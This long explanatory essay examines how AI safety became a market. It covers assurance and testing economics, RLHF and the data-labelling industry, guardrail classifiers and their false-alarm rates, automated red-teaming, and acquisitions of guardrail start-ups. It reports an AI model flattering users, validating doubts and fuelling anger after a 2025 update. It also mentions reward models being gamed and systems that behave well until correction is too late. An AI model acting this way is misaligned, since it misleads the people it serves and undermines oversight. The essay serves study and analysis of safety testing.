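# The commodification of AI safety: research, tests and certificates as products

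## What is for sale, and who pays

Commodification means turning something into a good or service for sale. This has recently happened to AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or aims their makers never intended. Most early work in the field was research that universities, charities and a few company teams gave away, but much of the work is now sold. A bank can buy software that stops its chatbot from giving out account details, a company that trains a large model can hire outsiders to attack it before release, and some insurers will cover losses when an AI system fails. Gartner (2026), which sells market analysis and advice to businesses, expects spending on products for securing AI to reach $2.8 billion in 2026, 83% more than the year before.

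### The goods

The most obvious product is software. A guardrail is a program that screens what goes into or comes out of an AI model and blocks what breaks a rule. When a traveller types a message to an airline's chatbot, the guardrail first checks it for problems such as an attempt to override the chatbot's instructions. The model then writes its answer, and a second check looks for personal data or abuse before the traveller sees it. Monitoring software records these exchanges and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Vendors also sell governance platforms, which keep an inventory of a company's AI systems and collect the documents that regulators ask for.

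Other sellers offer findings. In red-teaming, people try to make a system misbehave to find its faults. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. For example, a tester might give a model fifty hacking tasks and count how many it completes. An audit checks a system or a company against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Clients often want an audit mainly for the certificate that follows, a document from a third party stating that a company or product meets a named standard. The certificate matters to them because customers who would never read an audit will look at it.

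Insurance buyers instead get a promise of money after a loss. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance can still make systems safer, because an insurer can charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them. Developers may also pay outside groups for research, such as a study of how their model could deceive the people overseeing it, or help with interpretability, which is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

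### The buyers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly buy tests and research. They want to find faults before the public does and to get skills their own staff lack. They also want an evaluator, a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices, because outsiders will discount a company's praise for its own product. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many leading developers signed commitments that include support for external red-teaming and third-party evaluation (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

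Firms that deploy AI made by others want to avoid costly or embarrassing failures. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that most buyers were trying to limit damage to their reputation. In defence, where errors can kill, techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* lists other motives, including the need to check AI suppliers' claims about their products.

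Firms under a legal duty want proof that they have complied. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) attributes much of the demand for such platforms to regulation, which Gartner expects to reach 75% of the world's economies by 2030. Customers who buy because they have to are not always demanding. In interviews for the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026*, a respondent from a security firm with fewer than ten employees said that 90% of its clients come because a contract requires it, and that clients almost never come to improve their security. Another seller named "do nothing" as its biggest competitor. These are single remarks about ordinary cyber security, but the incentive probably carries over to AI, because a buyer who needs only the document has little reason to pay extra for a harder test.

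### Four ways of paying

In a developer-pays arrangement, the company under review pays its reviewer. A company that has hired a tester has a reason to hand over the model, but the tester's income then comes from a client who may dislike the results. Koivula and Tlaie describe how judgement can soften without fraud. The tester may depend on repeat contracts from one company, hold shares in it from an earlier job, or hope to work there next. They point to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts.

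When the customer pays, the firm that will use an AI system buys the guardrail or the test for itself. It has more reason to want an accurate result, because it will bear part of the loss if the system fails. The weakness of this arrangement is the tester's limited access to the system. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes levels of access ranging from a model's full inner workings to its paperwork alone, and reports that outside reviewers often struggle to get what they need. A business that rents a model from a developer cannot give its tester the training data, because it has never had the data itself.

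Reviewers funded by philanthropy don't depend on either kind of client. Foundations and donors have paid for a good deal of independent testing, but Koivula and Tlaie call this money unpredictable and too scarce to support a large industry. It also doesn't help reviewers get access from developers.

The remaining way to fund assessments is with pooled or public money. The German inspection bodies known as TÜV are an old precedent. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to do something similar. Each would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and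 pay the assessors, and rotate any who had worked with only one company for too long. This removes the assessors' reason to please a particular client. But the companies would still share an interest in lenient assessors, and they could stop paying if the scheme were voluntary.

Governments can pay directly. The UK roadmap set up an £11 million fund for new ways of checking highly capable AI, on the grounds that firms have only weak market incentives to invest in them.

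### Why safety is hard to buy

Someone who buys a safety test can't check its quality as easily as someone who buys a lock can try the door. The buyer gets a report, and if it lists few faults, the system may be sound or the tester may not have looked very hard.

Suppose a company is about to release a customer-service system with ten serious faults, and each fault will cost the company £20,000 if it reaches the public. One tester offers a thorough test that costs £120,000 and finds nine of the faults. Another runs a script that costs £10,000 and finds two. The thorough test saves the company £180,000, which is £60,000 more than it costs. The script saves £40,000, which is £30,000 more than it costs. If the company knew all this and could buy either test at cost, it would choose the thorough one.

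But both testers deliver a forty-page report with the same headings. If buyers cannot tell the two apart and think them equally likely, they will pay at most £110,000, the average of the £180,000 and £40,000 that the two tests are worth to them. The thorough tester then loses at least £10,000 on every job and leaves the trade. Buyers learn to expect the script, the price settles between £10,000 and £40,000, and every product ships with seven more faults. Economists call this adverse selection, which George Akerlof described in 1970 for used cars.

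If half the cost of each fault fell on the company's customers, the company would reject the thorough test even if it could judge quality perfectly. The test costs £120,000 and would save the company and its customers £180,000 in total, but only £90,000 of that would go to the company. The company would still buy the script, which costs £10,000 and would save it £20,000.

Tomei and colleagues make the same point with a formula for what an AI investment is worth to a firm:

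$$RAV = E(X) - \lambda \cdot \sigma(X)$$

Here $RAV$ is the risk-adjusted value, $E(X)$ the firm's average expected return, $\sigma(X)$ the spread of possible returns, and $\lambda$ the firm's dislike of uncertainty. $E(X)$ covers only the firm's own return, so harm to other people lowers it only if something, such as liability, makes the firm account for that harm. Tomei and colleagues therefore treat AI risk as a market failure. They propose standard disclosures so that insurers, investors and customers can price the risk, but they do not claim that markets alone will protect the public.

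Buyers also learn very little from experience when disasters are rare. Suppose a system that passed the script has a 5% chance of a disaster each year, and a system that passed the thorough test has a 1% chance. After five years, 77% of the first group and 95% of the second will have had no disaster, so most customers of either tester will be equally satisfied.

Where buyers can't easily judge quality, other trades check the people who do the checking, but AI has few such checks. DSIT found no system in the UK for establishing whether the tools on sale can find and reduce harms. It also cited a World Privacy Forum review in which about 38% of AI governance tools mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures. techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* lists an agreed competency framework and a professional body among the things the sector still lacks. Members of the public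 in DSIT's focus groups relied on familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks, which are useful shortcuts when backed by reliable checks but easy to exploit otherwise.

### The size of the market

The UK government has made one of the few attempts to count the sellers. DSIT's study estimated that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance, the government's term for ways of measuring and communicating whether AI systems deserve trust. They employed about 12,570 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. Only 84 specialised in assurance, up from 17 in a 2023 study. The largest group was made up of 225 AI developers, so many of the sellers also make the kind of product that needs checking. Members of the public in focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with profits to make.

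The UK government's 2026 analysis, a newer but narrower count, found 111 firms offering cyber security for AI systems, up from 66 a year earlier. Just over a fifth of them advertised red-teaming or similar attack tests. The 32 specialists among the 111 firms had an estimated £69.4 million in revenue and 417 staff, an average of about £2.2 million and 13 people each.

In November 2024 DSIT forecast that the UK assurance market could pass £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later the government's roadmap raised the forecast to £18.8 billion. Both forecasts start from the same £1.01 billion. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a summary by Frontier Economics, which did the calculations for DSIT, explains that the lower forecast extends the growth of the previous five years, while the higher one assumes that barriers to the wide use of AI come down. That assumption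 accounts for the whole gap. The lower forecast needs growth of about 18% a year and the higher one about 30%.

Worldwide figures differ much more. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth*, a think-tank briefing that asks for public investment in the industry, puts the global market for assurance technology at $276 billion in 2030. ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* relays an estimate from the analysts Dell'Oro Group of nearly $8 billion for the same year, for a narrower set of products. GII Research, which sells market studies, advertises one that forecasts an "AI safety market" of $16.56 billion in 2030. It also sells Global Insight Services' *AI Safety Tools Market Analysis and Forecast to 2035*, at $4,750 for a single reader, which forecasts a market of only $11.5 billion five years later. That study's own figures are slightly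 inconsistent, since $4.2 billion in 2025 growing at the stated 11.5% a year would reach about $12.5 billion by 2035.

Even a single forecaster's figures can be hard to reconcile. In February, Gartner forecast that spending on AI governance in 2026 would be $492 million. In August, it forecast $275 million for AI governance platforms in the same year. The two figures may well cover different things. In the August breakdown, nearly half of all spending on securing AI falls under "other". Because there is no settled list of what counts as a safety product, a forecaster can reach almost any total by widening or narrowing the category. The people who buy or quote these forecasts are often vendors, investors and campaigners who want a large total. Counts of firms, staff and revenue are much better evidence of the market's size.

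### Two views of what selling does

One view holds that safety work needs the market because companies can raise sums that charities cannot. Paladin Capital Group's *Safety Tech Market Value Exceeded $1 Billion in 2025* reports that more than $927 million went into AI safety, security and assurance firms that year, though this is an investor's own tally and calls for some caution. A product can also reach thousands of businesses that would never read a research paper, and the seller learns from sales whether anyone finds the work useful.

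The opposing view is that the market steers safety work towards what customers will pay for. Customers want protection from embarrassment, failed audits and lost contracts. Few will pay to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm strangers, so sellers who follow demand will work on that problem less and less. At worst, the result is safetywashing, which means presenting work as progress in safety when it is mainly something else, such as marketing or a gain in general capability.

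Both views could be right about different goods. A buyer can see every day how well a guardrail blocks insults, but may never see how well a test detects catastrophic behaviour. The way to tell is to examine what particular sellers worked on before and after they had customers, and how much of that work the customers could check.

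## Human feedback training: a safety method that became the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as research into how to give AI systems the goals people intend. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, and an industry grew up to supply the human judgements that RLHF requires. Developers buy these judgements to train chatbots to do what users ask. Customers pay for the resulting chatbots, though hardly any of them have heard of RLHF.

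### Learning a goal from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and learns to do more of whatever earns a high score, called the reward. Someone has to write the rule that sets the reward, which is hard for most things people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Any simple rule only approximates what people mean by that, so the robot may score well without producing what they wanted. The paper links this difficulty to wider worries that AI systems would pursue objectives at odds with human values.

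They had people judge behaviour rather than describe it. A contractor watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the robot then trained to raise the reward model's score. This works even for behaviour that people can recognise but can't demonstrate or define. The simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

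The main obstacle had been the prohibitive cost of having people grade all of the hundreds or thousands of hours of practice these programs need. A reward model did most of the grading instead, so contractors judged less than 1% of what the programs did, spending three to five seconds on each comparison.

The reward model needs a way to get from scores to predicted choices. Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards over each clip, but for a chatbot there is usually one score per answer, and the formula becomes

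$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of two answers and $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a person prefers A. Suppose the rewards are 1.2 and 0.2. Then $e^{1.2}$ is about 3.32 and $e^{0.2}$ about 1.22, so the chance that a person prefers the first answer is 3.32 / 4.54, or 73%. Only the gap counts: rewards of 5.2 and 4.2 give the same 73%. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players predicting who will win.

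To train the reward model, the researchers penalize it by $-\ln P$ for each choice, where $P$ is the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. If the model gave the first answer a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks that answer and 1.31 when they pick the second. The larger penalty changes the scores more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 73% to about 71%.

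### InstructGPT

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is a different skill from following instructions. It often ignored what users asked or made things up. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and called the result InstructGPT.

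The team, most of it from OpenAI's alignment group, hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Training then went through three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so each ranking gave the reward model many comparisons to learn from.
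3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

Left alone, the third step goes wrong. A reward model learns from a limited set of answers, and a language model that chases its score can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore charged the model for moving away from where it started. It trained to maximise

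$$E\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{\text{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

In the first bracket, $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The fraction compares how likely the model in training, $\pi^{RL}$, is to give that answer with how likely the imitation-trained model from step one, $\pi^{SFT}$, was to give it. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model.

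Suppose the answer has a reward of 1.2, as before, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the model has become 20 times more likely to give this answer than it was at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.3, which leaves a reward of 0.9. If it has become 20,000 times more likely, the penalty is 0.99, which leaves 0.21, about the same as for an answer with a reward of 0.2 whose probability hasn't changed.

The last term, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the model for predicting ordinary text well. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF had lowered scores on some standard language tests, a drop they call an "alignment tax".

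Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt to help it follow instructions. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of bias.

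These results were good for both safety and business, which makes it hard to say which of them the method served. The prompts reflected the business. Most came from people trying out OpenAI's models, and well over half asked for generated text or brainstorming. Early in the project, the contractors also marked answers as potentially harmful. This took too much guesswork about how people would use the text, so the team switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, the contractors put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

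Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the values the model had learned were the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves. Even within that group, contractors agreed with each other on the better answer only about 73% of the time.

### What came after

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave the public free access to a model trained this way. Developers have since changed nearly every part of the method. Anthropic's "constitutional AI", also from 2022, has a language model make many of the comparisons by checking answers against written principles. Direct preference optimisation, from 2023, drops the separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the preference formula with $\beta$ times the log of the fraction above, so the language model can learn directly from the comparisons.

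Human approval has also become one training signal among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training that still starts with the model imitating answers written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning then combines scores for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with OpenAI's written rules for its models, and liked by users. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check answers without a person having to compare them.

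The newest product is the training environment, a simulated workplace where an AI system attempts tasks and is graded by software or against a grading guide. Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* reports that Snorkel AI, which once sold software, now supplies finished datasets and environments to AI developers. Its experts design the tasks and write the grading guides, while AI does much of the quality control. Alex Ratner, Snorkel's chief executive, expects all useful training data to need some human input for the foreseeable future. His company benefits if he is right, but human work does seem to have moved from choosing between answers to defining what counts as success.

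### The trade in human judgement

The work that 40 contractors did in 2022 is now a large industry. Scale AI, which helped to recruit them, took in about $870 million in 2024, after telling investors to expect more than $1 billion (Weinberg and Huang, *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead of Share Sale*). Its rival Surge AI, which grew without outside investors, passed $1 billion that year (Vinn and Hu, 2025, *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*). Each company's revenue is many times that of the average British firm specialising in AI security, which is $2.2 million.

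Mercor has grown fastest. It started in 2023 as a hiring tool and now pays lawyers, doctors, writers and scientists to judge and correct AI models. According to documents obtained by The Information, a technology news site, its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting, adds that about 91% of the revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on.

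Mercor's chief executive has claimed a much higher figure, an annualised $2 billion, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Both figures could be right, because an annualised rate multiplies a recent month by twelve and Mercor was growing quickly. But contractors reportedly receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, which would leave the company 30–40% of either figure. Investors still valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, when it raised $750 million, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

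A business with so few customers can lose them quickly. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion, and several of Meta's competitors stopped buying from Scale, presumably because a supplier of training data learns a lot about what its clients are trying to build. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that Scale has since cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves frontier developers and turned towards large businesses and government agencies. Mercor lost Meta as a customer in 2026 after a security breach, though OpenAI and Anthropic stayed.

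Mercor is also hedging against a decline in demand for human feedback. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, which builds training environments. Mercor's chief executive was among Deeptune's backers (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

Buyers in this market can judge quality better than most buyers of safety tests. A developer can check how often two contractors agree, or train a model on a batch of data and see whether its scores improve. That is probably one reason the market grew so large. But the scores are the developer's own, and the data now covers far more than safety. Snorkel names coding as one of its biggest areas of demand, and Mercor's experts work on legal reasoning and medical analysis. The revenue figures don't separate data that makes a model safer from data that makes it better at a job, so they don't measure spending on safety.

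### Did the research help safety?

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, answered its critics in a blog post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people evaluate its actions and train it on their evaluations. He expects simple versions to fail eventually, because people can't always judge consequences and because a system might behave well until it is too late to correct it. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought the approach was too expensive. He argues that someone had to show it worked before anyone would take its deeper problems seriously. He also points out that several proposals for supervising more capable systems use the same components.

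Critics mainly argue that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so sped up the development of the dangerous systems it was supposed to make safe. Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, that imitation worked nearly as well, and that companies would eventually have adopted RLHF anyway. He made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

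One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found its argument baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release. The commenter wrote that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that brought something like $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact to the free chat window, the training as a conversational assistant and the public's ignorance of how good language models had already become. He thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same impact.

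Both sides looked for a natural experiment. OpenAI had released one model trained by imitation and then, days before ChatGPT, another trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. Another commenter had found the older model poor at dialogue and ChatGPT clearly better. But the two models may also have learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The critic later cited the erratic chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023 as an example of what happens without RLHF, calling it "economically unviable". That argument depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

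InstructGPT offers better evidence than either, though it is narrow. Ouyang and colleagues compared their RLHF model with one of the same size trained only to imitate, and contractors preferred the RLHF model 73% of the time. By the preference formula, that is a reward gap of about 1, as in the example above. So imitation did not work nearly as well, at least according to the people whose preferences the model had learned. The comparison does not show how many customers the gap attracted.

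The two sides ended up closer on the size of the harm than they began. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably agree with that, and guessed that a one-year rise of this size would bring forward human-level general AI by less than a week. The critic expected more harm, because more of the money would go directly towards such AI, and saw some chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies altogether.

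Another commenter argued that the safety researchers' work achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding AI up if they would not have. This is too simple, because work that only brings a method forward can still do good if researchers use the extra time to find its faults, and any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. But if Christiano discounts the harm by arguing that RLHF was inevitable, he can't also claim its full benefit. His case needs evidence that safety researchers gained more from the early start than product teams did, and neither side produced any. The same overlap between safety and capability makes progress hard to measure in other safety work, where scores often rise with general capability.

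### When users approve of the wrong thing

Critics also say that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to avoid answers that look bad to the person judging them, and some bad answers look fine. OpenAI accidentally demonstrated this in public in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

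OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer 1.2 and a flattering one 0.2, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 1.6. If the thumbs signal carries 30% of the weight, the honest answer gets a combined score of 0.90 and the flattering one 0.62. At 50%, the honest answer gets 0.70 and the flattering one 0.90, so training favours flattery. Only the weighting has changed, and the thumbs signal may still be accurate for most other conversations.

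The people giving feedback had changed too. OpenAI had screened InstructGPT's contractors, given them detailed instructions and asked them to consider truthfulness. ChatGPT's users, who are customers, give feedback by pressing a button when they like an answer.

The checks before release failed in a similar way. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test to measure sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the model.

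The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the old version. Feedback from the market corrected the mistake within days because millions of people were using the model and the flattery was easy to spot. A model that gave subtly worse advice in a pleasant tone might have kept its good ratings for much longer.

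In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is still a measure of approval. It went further in a fuller account a few days later, saying it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural faults such as deception as grounds for stopping a launch, even when user trials look good.

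## Guardrails and red-teaming tools: start-ups bought by security companies

OpenAI could undo its flattering update by restoring the old model, but a bank or an airline that rents a model from a developer usually can't do that. Instead, it puts a guardrail around the model and tests the combination for weak points. Start-ups wrote much of the software for both jobs. Between 2024 and 2026, larger companies agreed to buy five well-known ones. OpenAI was one of the buyers, and the other four sell security or networking products.

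### How a guardrail decides

A typical guardrail contains a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to tell acceptable text from unacceptable text. It scores each message, say from 0 to 1, on how likely it is to break a rule. The customer or the vendor chooses a threshold, and the guardrail blocks everything that scores above it. A message that scores 0.62 gets through if the threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.5. The guardrail then scores the answer from the model it protects in the same way.

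Other guardrails use a large language model to judge whether a text breaks a written policy. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) reports that these judges are typically five to ten times slower than classifiers. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), which compared many guardrails on the same prompts, found that those based on language models generally detect more attacks but raise more false alarms.

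Screening both the request and the answer stops more attacks than screening only one, but it also blocks more harmless conversations. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless text, the two together will block about 2% of harmless exchanges. If each check misses 5% of attacks, and the misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks will get past both. The actual share is probably higher, because an attack that fools one check is more likely to fool the other.

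### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests in a month, of which 1,000 are attacks. If its guardrail blocks 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests, it will block 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless requests. Only about 9% of the 10,940 blocked requests are attacks.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

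where $p$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. When attacks are rare, $f$ matters far more than $d$. Perfect detection would raise the share of real alarms only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or one harmless request in every 1,050.

Harmless requests far outnumber attacks, so a guardrail's overall accuracy can be misleading. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled 96.1% of prompts correctly, but it caught only 49.7% of the attacks, and only 45.3% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. These figures imply that about 3.5% of the prompts were attacks, so a program that let everything through would have been right about 96.5% of the time.

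A customer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the guardrail will then miss more attacks. Suppose a higher threshold lowers detection to 80% and false alarms to 0.1%. Suppose also that each false alarm costs the customer £1 in support calls and lost sales, and that each successful attack costs the customer £20 and other people £80.

| Setting | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost to the customer | Cost to everyone |
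|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 1,000 | 0 | £20,000 | £100,000 |
| Low threshold | 50 | 9,990 | £10,990 | £14,990 |
| High threshold | 200 | 999 | £4,999 | £20,999 |

The customer will choose the high threshold, which saves it £5,991 compared with the low one. With harm to other people included, the low threshold would be better by £6,009. The customer isn't being careless, because its guardrail prevents most of the harm, but it has set the guardrail to suit its own costs.

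The same numbers affect what a seller can charge. At the low threshold, cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% without missing any more attacks would save the customer £8,991, while catching all 50 missed attacks would save only £1,000. A seller guided by revenue will therefore work on false alarms first, even if the missed attacks are the most harmful ones.

### Accuracy claims and independent tests

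Guardrail developers can report much better figures than these. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which introduces a guardrail of that name, reports that it missed 1.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 0.42% of harmless requests. An alternative not trained for the same domain wrongly flagged 35.7%, so tailoring a guardrail to one line of business may help.

But the 0.42% comes from one false alarm in 238 harmless requests. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%, which would give the chatbot above about 23,000 false alarms a month instead of about 4,200. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 harmless requests with no false alarms. The requests also came from the domain COGNIT-Guard was built for, and another customer's traffic could be quite different.

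Independent tests give worse results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models from seven organisations and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts compared with prompts from public tests. The models may have seen the public prompts in training, which could explain the drop. All ten models were free to download, so the result doesn't show how paid products would perform.

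*TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrail models on users' prompts, the reasoning models write before answering, and final answers. The guardrails differed greatly in how they balanced missing dangerous content against flagging safe content, and some kinds of attack fooled them more easily than others. Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma models blocked so much safe content that *TRACE* considers them much less useful in practice.

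That is almost the reverse of Llama Guard 2's result in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, where it missed half the attacks but, by the figures above, wrongly flagged only about 2% of harmless prompts. The two tests used different prompts, and the same classifier's results differed so much that a buyer learns little from a single published score. The buyer could learn more by running a guardrail on a few thousand of its own past requests and reading what gets blocked. This would measure false alarms well but reveal little about missed attacks, because the buyer has few real attacks to test with and may not recognise the ones it has.

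Guardrails can also perform worse on real traffic than in tests. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* cites early evaluations on real-world data in which moderation systems based on language models caught as few as 43.1% of complex violations.

### Free classifiers

A company can download a free classifier instead of buying one. Besides Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the options include IBM's Granite Guardian, Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and WildGuard from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The companies on this list make their money from other products, which a free classifier probably makes easier to adopt.

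Free classifiers limit what a vendor can charge. If a free one saves an airline £13,000 per million requests and a paid one saves £15,000, the vendor can charge at most the £2,000 difference plus what the airline would have spent on running the free one. Running it can be expensive, because someone has to host the classifier, choose the threshold, handle complaints and keep up with new attacks. Computing needs also vary widely, and the guardrails in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* needed from 91 megabytes to 26 gigabytes of memory.

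This may be why vendors advertise so much besides detection. SMEStreet's *F5 to Acquire CalypsoAI to Bring Advanced AI Guardrails to Large Enterprises* reproduces the announcement of F5's purchase of the start-up CalypsoAI. The announcement promotes central control of policies and audit logs that help customers comply with European data protection and AI law. Customers can't download those from a model library as easily as a classifier. Microsoft and Amazon also compete with the start-ups by offering content filters alongside the cloud computing that their customers already rent. A start-up with only a good classifier is in a weak position against both downloadable classifiers and cloud companies, so it has a reason to sell itself to a company with more to offer.

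### Red-teaming by subscription

In automated red-teaming, software does most of the attacking. The program takes prompts from a library, or has a language model write new ones, and sends them to the customer's chatbot. Another program grades the replies, and the customer receives a list of failures with transcripts. Vendors sell continuous testing because a new model version, a change in the chatbot's instructions or a newly discovered attack can make earlier results out of date. CalypsoAI tested systems with thousands of simulated attack prompts each month, according to *F5 To Buy CalypsoAI In $180 Million Deal* (Chowdhry, 2025).

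Buyers can check the failures that a red-teaming test reports. A transcript in which a chatbot reveals someone's account details proves that there is a fault, and an engineer can send the same prompt again after a repair. A report with no failures is as hard to judge as any other clean safety test. Frontier developers also buy more specialised tests, such as the hacking tests sold by the company Irregular.

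Promptfoo, a start-up founded in 2024, shows how customers can change such a product. It began as a free, open-source tool for evaluating prompts and model behaviour, and later added a paid platform for company security teams (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026)). In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, recall quickly realising that the need for adversarial tests was the biggest obstacle to releasing AI products, especially in large companies. Customers drew their attention to a real problem, which is the kind of feedback that supporters of the market have in mind, and more than 350,000 developers have used the tool. But the customers wanted to remove an obstacle to release, a narrower aim than making AI safe.

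### The purchases

The buyers have published most of the dates and prices, but Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024) and OpenAI (2026) give no price.

| Start-up | Buyer | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Completed September 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Completed July 2025 | $634.5 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Agreed September 2025 | $180 million |
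| Lakera | Check Point | Completed late 2025 | About $190 million in cash, net |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Agreed March 2026 | Undisclosed |

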